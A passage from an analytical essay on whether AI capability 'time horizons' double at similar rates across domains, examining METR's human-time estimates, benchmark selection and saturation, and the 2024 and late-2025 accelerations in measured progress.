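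ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, the most thorough test of METR's own human times, found that the software doubling time barely changed. METR normally treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in these times, including on tasks where no one succeeded, widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%.

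ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, because the test needs data that METR has not published. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. Suppose the people who did 16-hour tasks would be twice as fast on the same task as those who did one-minute tasks. These tasks are about ten doublings apart, and correcting the bias would make them eleven doublings apart, so γ would be 1.1. A doubling time of 4.3 months would then be corrected to 3.9 months. The bias would have to be much larger than twofold to change the software trend much.

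This robustness does not extend to domains where people guessed how long most of the tasks take humans. In a comment on the news site Transformer, a critic of METR's chart argues that the other domains' trends can't confirm METR's because they share its sources of error: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks have similar problems with realism, and AI developers train their models heavily for all the benchmarks.

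The critic is right that the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent. Random errors in guessed times, for instance, would shorten the doubling time in every domain, but by different amounts depending on how noisy the guesses were and how widely the task lengths varied. To produce matching rates, the errors would have to offset the real differences between domains, and nothing about guessing makes that likely. Heavy training for the benchmarks could also cause models to improve at similar rates on all of them, but that improvement would be real, at least on those tasks.

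### Does exponential growth come from human time?

The last step is to measure progress in doublings of human time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, argues that this scale could make steady progress look exponential. Lewis's proposal is that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how far its difficulty exceeds the person's ability:

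time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each additional unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long. A less able person takes longer than a more able one by the same factor on every task.

Research on human test-taking supports this proposal. The times people take, from simple reactions to whole untimed tests, are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In a common statistical model, these times rise exponentially with the gap between a question's difficulty and a person's ability. METR's data also fit the pattern, since different people's times on the same task differ more by multiples than by fixed numbers of minutes.

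Large differences in completion time need not mean equally large differences in ability. Lewis would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral student's qualifying exam in mathematics. The student would be far quicker, but Lewis doubts we would call the student better at mathematics by the same factor.

If human time grows exponentially with task difficulty in every domain, exponential growth in horizons would be unsurprising. Suppose a model can do tasks one unit harder each year. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by ten, so the horizon grows tenfold a year even though ability rises linearly. This argument isn't specific to software, so it could explain why METR found no domain with growth clearly slower than exponential.

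Lewis points to METR's own suite as an example. Models' total scores on it have risen in roughly straight lines, with a bend in 2024, while their horizons have grown exponentially. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in total score.

The figure of six points comes largely from METR's choice of tasks. If tasks are spread evenly over 17 doublings of length, each doubling of the horizon lets a model complete another seventeenth of them, or about six percentage points. If METR had spread the lengths evenly in hours instead, doubling a short horizon would have added few points, and doubling a long one many. But the choice of tasks does not determine how fast models' scores rise. Lewis acknowledges that the good fit between human time and AI performance is an empirical finding.

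Nguyen and Fithian's results give Lewis's idea some independent support. They estimated ability without converting it to human time and still got almost the same trend as METR. So on this suite, how hard a task is for AI is roughly proportional to the logarithm of human time, apart from the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. The video results show that the relationship can fail elsewhere, although for those METR had video lengths, not the times people needed.

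Lewis also argues that AI ability has no fixed units, so the data can't show whether it is growing exponentially or linearly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes of human time measured ability directly, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the update was 1.3 doublings, which seems more reasonable, but choosing a scale for that reason is a judgment.

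The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. Under its S-shaped curve, a rise from 27% to 88% on a benchmark counts as three times the gain of a rise from 27% to 50%. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The broad trend would remain much the same under those curves.

The lack of a natural unit makes less difference when comparing doubling times. Suppose human time doubles s times for each unit of difficulty, and the difficulty that models can handle rises by v units a year. Then

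doublings per year = s × v

Halving the unit of difficulty would double v and halve s, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Two researchers could therefore measure ability differently and still agree on how fast the horizon was doubling.

Lewis's argument explains why the trends would be straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but not why they would be parallel. Two domains have the same doubling time only if s × v is the same in both. Nothing in the research Lewis cites suggests that s should be the same for fixing software as for clicking through a website. Similar values of s × v still need an explanation, such as similar training or a shared ability, or else they are partly a coincidence.

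Time may also be the right unit for economic questions, even if it is a poor unit of ability. Employers often pay for labour by the hour, so the ability to do tasks twice as long could be worth roughly twice as much. Lewis thinks this helps only a little, because horizons have tracked productivity only loosely. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a decrease of about 20% to, with many caveats, an increase of about 20%.

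A forecaster can estimate, without settling what ability is, when AI will be able to do a day's work in a domain where it can now do only a few minutes' worth. Going from five minutes to eight hours takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 26 months at four months per doubling and 53 months at eight. The estimate depends on accurate human times at both ends of that range, and on a doubling time measured in that domain rather than borrowed from software.

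## Does the choice of benchmarks hide slower or faster domains?

A survey of doubling times can cover only domains that have a usable benchmark, even if its human times are perfect and its slope is right. METR compared domains using benchmarks with public scores for many leading models. Researchers tend to keep publishing scores on a benchmark only while the scores are changing. If very slow and very fast domains rarely produce benchmarks with enough public scores, the measured doubling times would look alike even if doubling times varied widely across all domains.

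### From floor to ceiling

A benchmark gives a growth rate only while scores move between the floor, where models fail nearly everything, and the ceiling, where they pass nearly everything. Roughly speaking, the best models cross the benchmark when their horizon rises from the length of its shortest tasks to the length of its longest. So

doubling time = months to cross the benchmark / log₂(longest task / shortest task)

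METR calculated its rates in much this way, using the calendar time the horizon took to rise from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of task lengths, or through as much of that range as the scores covered.

Suppose a benchmark's tasks run from four minutes to four hours. The longest task is 60 times as long as the shortest, or 5.9 doublings. If β is 0.6 and the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best score rises from about 19% to 81% as the horizon grows from four minutes to four hours.

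| Time to cross | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 2 months |
| 24 months | 4 months |
| 36 months | 6 months |
| Nearly 10 years | 20 months |

A benchmark that models cross in six months may yield only two or three record scores before people stop using it, and one that takes ten years may never attract enough entries to show a trend. If most of the remaining benchmarks span about six doublings in task length and take one to three years to cross, they will give doubling times of two to six months, whatever their subject, which is the range METR found for programming, mathematics and science questions. The practice AIME papers come close to that span, since their adjusted times run from about five minutes to four hours. At a doubling time of three months, models would cross them in about 17 months.

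Progress in a slow domain would still be visible, however. If the horizon doubled every 20 months, the best score would rise from 19% to about 30% in two years. That rise would go unrecorded only if researchers lost interest.

A flat series also doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. Suppose the best model's horizon is four seconds when the benchmark comes out, and its score is below 1%. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would take two years to reach the length of the shortest task. The domain would be far behind but progressing at the usual rate.

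### How many benchmarks survive?

Most benchmarks do not produce a usable trend. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, and only 17% (654) had at least five successive records spread over a year or more.

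Ott and colleagues sorted the score curves of those 654 benchmarks by shape. About 43% grew steadily, 35% came close to their final level early and then barely moved, and 22% stayed flat before rising sharply. A steadily growing time horizon would produce a sharp rise after a flat period if it started well below the length of the benchmark's shortest tasks, but so would a real breakthrough. The database contained only about a third of published record results, so it makes more benchmarks look neglected than really were.

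More recent counts show the same pattern. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers on AI models for satellite images and other geographic data. The papers used about 400 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. The number of benchmarks that appeared in a single paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks. It classes seven of them as popular, and 137 of the 195 have stale code repositories.

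None of this shows that progress was flat on the neglected benchmarks. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones and found that 35% of the popular ones had a dedicated leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. The popular datasets also suited more kinds of task and came more often from leading institutions. A survey that relies on leaderboards therefore covers a small and unusual share of benchmarks. But the comparison did not include the speed of progress, so progress on the missing benchmarks could be slower, faster or no different.

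Popular benchmarks often have short useful lives. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best score rose from 43.9% in 2020, with GPT-3, to 86.4% in 2023, with GPT-4. GPT-4.1 added only about four points by 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, which means nearly all the measurable progress took place within three years.

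*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. Saturation had already reached 43% of those less than two years old, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Keeping test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a limited number of questions. On a 1,000-question test, five models scoring between 85% and 90% would count as saturating it, but so would five models scoring between 15% and 20%. They call the second case stagnation and say that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some on which progress has stalled, and these are the ones that would help identify slow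 domains. The sample also includes only benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards, so it excludes most neglected ones.

### Suites too wide for the argument

METR's software tasks span a wide enough range of lengths to test whether the doubling time merely reflects how long benchmarks typically last, which narrower benchmarks can't do. The range covers nearly 17 doublings, so if models had crossed it in a typical benchmark lifetime of two years, the doubling time would have been 1.4 months. Instead, the horizon took about seven years to grow from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is 14 doublings at an average of six months each.

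The same suite could have shown a much slower trend. With a doubling time of 20 months, the horizon would still have doubled about four times in those seven years. METR also tested many of the older models long after their release, so the series did not depend on researchers staying interested in a benchmark. The cybersecurity tasks that Peters and Lyptus used cover a wide range too. The window argument is therefore a serious worry for contest mathematics and science questions, but it does little to explain the software trend.

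Even when tasks cover a wide range, their mix can affect the measured doubling time. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

Benchmark suites this wide are rare outside software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI says its study of whether progress has accelerated was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases, and it would like more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

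### Choosing domains by expected progress

Selection can also happen before a benchmark exists, because few researchers want to spend a year building a test on which every model scores zero. METR acknowledges that people may build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress in the months after publication, which would bias its comparison towards fast domains.

METR's comparison included only one domain with a very short horizon, computer use, so it could not show whether lagging domains usually catch up or stagnate. METR also points out that the benchmarks barely cover the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In medicine, Ott and colleagues cite their earlier study, which compared what clinicians wanted automated with the available datasets. Clinicians most wanted help with documentation and administrative work, and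 no benchmark covered either.

Driving was the only domain in the comparison for which METR did not use a benchmark. Volunteers report when they take over from Tesla's software, whether or not the software is improving, and the distance between takeovers has no upper limit. Driving was also the only domain with a doubling time as long as 20 months. We would expect this if benchmarks hid slow domains, but it is only one case.

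In Epoch AI's analysis, Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, the choice of benchmarks would reveal lagging domains rather than hide them, but it could still make their progress look too fast. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the benchmark's creators keep only the 100 or so that it failed. That model scores zero on the finished benchmark. A new model with the same even chance on each task would score about 50%, so the chart would show a large jump without any progress.

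Fast domains are more likely to be left out because models do well from the start. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass, and a test that models pass within months gives too few data points to estimate a trend. The survey could therefore be missing both fast and slow domains, but it contains direct evidence only of a slow one.

### What saturation does to the rate

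Saturation can bias a growth rate or just make it uncertain. METR found that human time stopped predicting success on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, once models had nearly mastered it. A model that gets almost everything right may miss the rest for reasons unrelated to length, such as a wrong answer key. METR suspected faulty labels when OpenAI's o3-mini had a long horizon but a low β, meaning that length only weakly predicted its success. METR left out such models in some cases, which loses information about the latest progress, but keeping them could produce a horizon that looks precise but means little.

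AISI has the same difficulty in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview solved even the longest task, of 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could not tell at what length the model would start to fail. AISI's token limit keeps horizons measurable, but it lowers the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. The limit therefore probably makes the doubling time look longer than it would with a much higher limit. Adding more tasks of the same length would not remove this bias.

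On METR's older suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. According to Cotra, the model could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR has since corrected a fitting mistake that had lengthened horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones, and its estimate is now 12 hours.

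Such an interval makes short-term comparisons almost useless. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 4.9 hours. Even if that figure were exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from three weeks to 21 months. The interval matters much less over two years. At METR's rate since 2024, even a true horizon of 66 hours would only shorten the average doubling time from 2.9 months to 2.2.

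Wide uncertainty intervals make it easier for two domains to appear to match. If one domain's doubling time could be anywhere from two to eight months and another's from three to ten, the doubling times could be equal, but one domain could also be progressing several times as fast as the other.

METR thinks errors in human times also make the trend too steep, because they mainly lengthen the newest models' horizons. Faulty questions on a test like MMLU instead flatten the trend, because they stop scores from rising even if models continue to improve. Saturation can therefore shorten or lengthen measured doubling times, so it would not push every domain towards the same rate.

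### The cost of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people must first be timed doing them. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would need to find an experienced programmer with four working weeks to spare. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would take 9,600 hours and cost at least $480,000, even if every attempt succeeded. Kwa and colleagues needed 2,529 hours for their entire original suite.

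Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the cost of a human attempt, but keeps the suite useful for only one more doubling of AI time horizons. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, the cost of timing a person on the longest tasks would have to grow tenfold a year to keep up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new suite includes tasks far longer than the original ones. METR could afford the longer tasks because it relied mostly on estimated human times.

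Longer tasks may also be easier to divide. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, whereas a month-long software project usually splits into parts they can do in parallel. If AI agents could split projects cleanly, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length. A modest gain in ability would then increase its time horizon sharply. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Still, a sudden change in the doubling time at these lengths could come from the tasks rather than the models.

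### A study that avoids selection

A better study would choose its domains and tasks before anyone had seen a model's score on them. The domains could come from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Researchers would draw tasks at random within each domain, covering lengths from seconds to days, and time people on them. They would also fix the token budget, the success threshold and the method of estimating β before running the models, which would include older ones that are still available.

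To avoid hiding slower or faster domains, researchers would publish every series, including the flat ones. Suppose two leading models released two years apart have horizons within a factor of four of each other. The horizon has then doubled at most twice, so its average doubling time is at least 12 months, which would be a useful finding about a slow domain. If every model scored near zero, the study could report only that their horizons were shorter than the shortest tasks. If every model scored near 100%, it could report a minimum horizon. These limits don't give doubling times, but leaving them out would recreate the selection problem.

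The closest existing study is the survey of office work by Mertens and colleagues, who drew their tasks from that occupational catalogue instead of AI benchmarks. They found a doubling time of 2.7 months, which gives no sign of hidden slow progress in text-based work, though the flat slope makes it hard to compare with other domains. As an alternative, they measured the failure rate on tasks of a given length, which halved only about every 2.2 to 2.8 years. A broader study could report this measure even for domains where task length is a poor predictor of difficulty.

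Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to screen the catalogue, and kept only tasks where it estimated that a language model would save workers at least 10% of their time. This selected for usefulness, which may well correlate with speed of progress. Many of the rejected tasks are physical, so a language model could not attempt them, but any rejected tasks that are text-based would be a good place to look for slow domains.

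## Did progress speed up in all domains at the same time?

Two domains can have similar average doubling times by accident, or because people chose and scored their benchmarks in similar ways. Their growth rates are much less likely to change on the same date by accident. If a shared cause drives progress and that cause gets stronger, horizons should start growing faster in every domain at about the same time.

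This test works even if domains have different doubling times. If a shared input starts raising ability twice as fast, the doubling time halves in every domain, even if the same gain in ability adds more doublings in some domains than in others. A four-month doubling time becomes two months, and a 20-month one becomes ten. Many measurement errors also cancel out. If a bias in the estimates of how long tasks take humans makes a domain's doubling time look 30% too short, it does so both before and after the speed-up, so the ratio between the two rates is still right.

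If progress sped up in every domain at the same time, that would be evidence for a shared cause, but not for a single ability. The trends are mostly measured on the same models, and a developer could speed up all of them by training many separate skills harder. Different timing would be more informative. If progress sped up in software but not in another domain, then whatever sped it up in software didn't have the same effect there.

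### The bend of 2024

The clearest candidate for a shared speedup is 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's software time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

The six-month gap between those dates means little, because only a few models set records each year and the older ones' scores have wide margins of error. The interval for GPT-4's ECI score, for example, runs from 115 to 133. One commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* thinks the bend in METR's chart could be placed as late as mid-2024 if that better matches what developers were doing.

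The usual explanation for the speedup is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model that learns to break a problem into steps and catch its own mistakes could improve at many kinds of task at once. Total compute did not start growing faster in 2024, so a change of method is a more likely cause than a sudden increase in chips.

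But OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the ECI trend supposedly bent. The way researchers date a bend could explain the gap, because a sudden jump in the index can make the bend appear earlier than its cause. Suppose the index was rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points in September when reasoning models arrived, and then rose by 15 points a year. Straight lines fitted to the two periods would cross 3/(15 − 8) of a year, or about five months, before the jump, in April.

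Some of the speed-up may also have been unrelated to reasoning models. On Epoch AI's list, the best score in April 2024 was 127.3, for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. By late June, two non-reasoning models had scored higher, Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 130.0. But these differences are within the margins of error, and the best score had barely moved in the year before, so some catching up would not be surprising.

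### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful test using four measures of progress. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The other two were ability scales that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions or attempts, one for mathematics and one for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

It then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a jump and a change of speed. A third was a line with one bend, placed where the data best supported it. The other five curved upwards with varying sharpness, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

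A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early models only and measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process.

| Measure | Mainly covers | First forecast uses data up to | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
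| METR 50% horizon (logarithm) | Software | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH, mock AIME papers, FrontierMath, MathArena | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No |

On the first three measures, the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. For METR's time horizons, that means doubling in a third to half the time. Epoch AI reached much the same conclusions whether it used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

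The evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its size or shape. On each measure, several of the upward-curving lines predicted the later data well, but they imply different future growth rates. Epoch AI also chose its curves in 2026, when the acceleration was already well known, so it had some idea of what the later data would show.

The three measures are also not independent. The ECI includes many mathematics and programming benchmarks, so it was likely to speed up if progress on those did. Comparing METR's software tasks with the mathematics index is more useful because the two share no tasks. Progress on both sped up when reasoning models arrived, which is good evidence of a common cause in those two domains.

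By contrast, a single straight line, with no speed-up, predicted the WeirdML results best, even though these problems are close to software and a computer can score the answers. WeirdML's average doubling time is close to METR's for software over a similar period, so the averages alone would suggest that the two shared a trend.

Epoch AI suggests the benchmark's rules are the reason. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which is not how developers have recently been training their models to work. If that is right, the new training helped much less when models had to work in an unfamiliar way, even on a related subject.

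Or there may have been a bend that nobody could detect, because the WeirdML data contain only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Suppose five models were spread evenly over that year, the true trend was 10 points a year, and each score had a random error of about 3 points. The measured trend could then easily be anywhere from 2 to 18 points a year. If the true trend later rose to 20 points a year, the change would be hard to detect.

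Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not be general, because all three measures that showed it are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, and both have many problems whose answers a computer can check. The estimated rates of progress in cybersecurity also rose in the more recent periods, but cybersecurity has many checkable tasks too. Researchers have hardly tested whether progress also sped up in domains that lack such tasks.

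### Did the tests change instead?

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* raised the possibility that the speed-up in METR's data came from its choice of coding tasks, and used the ECI as a check. The ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the two measures seemed to corroborate each other. Lewis offers another explanation, that the same distortion affects both.

The argument about the ECI is that many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do especially well. When such benchmarks make up more of the index, it gives more weight to the abilities that are improving fastest.

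Suppose models' only abilities are knowledge, which improves by 1 unit a year, and reasoning, which improves by 3. An index that weights them equally rises by 2 units a year. If new benchmarks shift the weights to 10% knowledge and 90% reasoning, the index rises by 2.8 units a year, which is 40% faster, even though neither ability has started improving faster.

METR's suite did not change in this way, because old and new models attempt the same tasks. But about the easiest quarter of those tasks are single actions that take a person a few seconds, and most of the rest take much longer. Lewis found that models' total scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

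Lewis expects longer tasks to show larger differences between models, because a long task is roughly a chain of short ones. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. A model that improved at a steady pace would therefore gain points faster once it reached the longer tasks. Since METR's horizons rise exponentially with the total score, the horizon trend would steepen too.

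Several findings fit this account. In the ECI, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice if the fitting omits a step that pulls the estimates towards zero. In METR's original study, the longer tasks alone gave a steeper trend than the whole suite. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls if its failures on short tasks are counted as successes. This could happen if short and long tasks have different slopes but a single curve is fitted to both.

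WeirdML also fits, because it is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination and its trend didn't bend. In the mathematics index, the only part from before 2024 has 30–40% lower discrimination than the later parts. Lewis thinks the bend there looks smaller than the ECI's, as expected if a smaller change in discrimination caused it, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive". The benchmarks may really have become better at separating models, and the ECI may have correctly allowed for it. Most of the scores come from recent models, which do nearly perfectly on the old benchmarks. This could also explain the pattern, because a benchmark seems to have low discrimination when every model scores near the ceiling.

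Some of the other evidence is just as ambiguous. A real acceleration would also produce a steeper trend on METR's longer tasks, because only recent models can do them. WeirdML's straight line fits Epoch AI's explanation, that developers weren't training for such conditions, as well as it fits Lewis's.

Lewis's account also doesn't easily explain the timing. On that account, the ECI trend would have bent when researchers published a wave of new benchmarks, but METR's would have bent when models became good enough to finish the short tasks. These need not happen in the same year. Researchers could have published the new benchmarks in response to the same improvement in models, but then the improvement was at least partly real.

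METR's change of tasks in January 2026 made the measured trend faster, but by much less than the bend. Changing the mix of tasks doesn't fully test the theory, though. Nguyen and Fithian got almost the same chart as METR when they estimated ability without using human times. This makes it unlikely that the time scale created the bend, but they used METR's tasks, so any distortion from the tasks could remain.

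A better test would refit the trends on a fixed set of tasks. For the ECI, researchers could fit one index to benchmarks from before 2024 and another to later ones, and see whether both bend. Lewis did not try this because the scores are already sparse, and dropping half of them might hide a real bend. Evaluators could fill many of the gaps by running older models that are still available on the newer benchmarks. They could also repeatedly delete benchmarks at random, removing the same number each time as the split removes. If the bend usually survived random deletions but vanished when only benchmarks from one period remained, Lewis would probably be right.

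METR's series needs a different fix, which is to add easier tasks that still involve several steps, so that old and new models could be tested on the same kind of task. Removing the short tasks would leave early models with scores near zero, so there would be no early trend to compare with the later one.

### Horizons without written reasoning

If reasoning models caused the bend, preventing models from writing out their reasoning should affect how fast horizons grow. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measured horizons under that restriction and found that they doubled only about once a year. Across the study's task categories, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, or 2.8-fold to 1.9-fold growth a year.

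METR's software horizons, measured with written reasoning and tools, doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, about four times as fast. The tasks differ as well as the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does suggest that much of the recent pace depends on how models work through a task, and not only on how much they can do in a single step.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that growth in training compute alone would also double horizons about once a year. The similarity to the doubling time in *Think Fast* could be a coincidence, because better algorithms, not just more compute, should have improved answers given without written reasoning.

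In *Think Fast*, the slowest category took about 1.6 times as long to double as the fastest. By comparison, a doubling time of seven months is 3.5 times as long as one of two months. The estimates are noisy, so the true rates could be equal or could differ more than the estimates do. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that domains progress at similar rates when models work on them in the same way, and that the way of working determines the rate. Two domains with equal doubling times might then start to progress at different rates if developers found a way to use long reasoning in only one of them.

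This also makes published rates harder to compare. If a series starts with models that answer immediately and ends with models that reason for an hour, its growth reflects a change of method as well as improvement in the underlying model. A series for another domain that begins after that change may show a longer doubling time, even if reasoning helped both domains equally.

### Developers did not all speed up together

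In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by developer and argues that the 2024 bend in the ECI reflected a speed-up at OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast and overtook the others, so for a while the frontier trend was just OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

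A rough calculation from the scores that Epoch AI published supports the first part of this:

| Developer | Models compared | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.5 |

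OpenAI's increase is more than twofold here partly because the later period includes the jump to reasoning models. The result depends a good deal on the choice of models, and the early scores are uncertain, but Anthropic's trend has no obvious bend in 2024.

An input that the whole industry shares, such as cheaper chips, does not explain this pattern well, because it should have reached both companies at about the same time. A training method fits better, because each developer can adopt it on its own schedule.

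It also counts against Lewis's explanation, though not decisively. If new benchmarks had only stretched the top of the scale, progress should have sped up for Anthropic's models at the same time as for OpenAI's. If the benchmarks favoured reasoning models, Anthropic should have benefited once it had one, and this partly happened. Its score rose by 7.5 points in the four months to February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning mode, but by only about two points in the next five months. Benchmarks that favour reasoning models could explain the first rise, but not why the trend steepened only in late 2025.

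### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

METR measured this later bend using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It estimated that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

The confidence interval does not capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. The speed-up is only 1.4-fold when models from all developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

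The estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the bend in the trend is placed. Anthropic published estimates for more than one starting point when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Over eight months of progress in two* sets them out. With a bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With a bend at Opus 4.6, released only ten weeks later, growth rose 4.28-fold. So few models follow the later bend that Mythos largely determines the slope after it.

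Mythos could also have been a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public models alone. But METR also had scores for unreleased models. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a jump with no change in pace.

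Progress may have both jumped once and sped up. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. The difference between a jump and faster growth matters for forecasts. If progress is normally 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 8 points brings it forward by about six months, while doubling the rate brings it forward by another year every year.

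METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but nostalgebraist suspects that it comes largely from training reasoning models at scale, a gain that reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress again after the 2024 doubling, the frontier as a whole should be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have roughly doubled its pace only once.

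The explanations are compatible, because better reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. Lorica notes that METR thought factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Even the redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

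The larger problem for comparing domains is that 1.9 is a single number for an index built from many benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks all counted equally and were improving at the same speed. If half of them then tripled their speed and the rest didn't change, the index would show a twofold speed-up, much as it would if every domain had doubled its speed. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

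Mythos's results give some reason to doubt that the speed-up was uniform. The model was well above trend on Anthropic's index and on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but Todd reports that outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the public ECI, which uses a different and probably smaller set of benchmarks.

Tracking each developer's scores separately in each domain would be a much stronger test of whether reasoning training is a common cause. If it is, OpenAI's scores in mathematics, software and computer use should all have started rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If only the mathematics and software scores rose faster at each company, the cause was probably specific to the kinds of task that developers could train on. Separate tracking would also make it harder to attribute a speedup to a change in a benchmark, because that would affect both companies' scores at the same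 time.

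## Do the rates carry over to messy work and work that is hard to score?

The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check most answers. Most of the other doubling times also come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Much of the work people do is messier and harder to score. A programmer's code has to satisfy colleagues as well as pass tests, and a manager may not learn for months whether a decision was right. If the doubling times reflect one general trend in AI, it should appear in this kind of work too.

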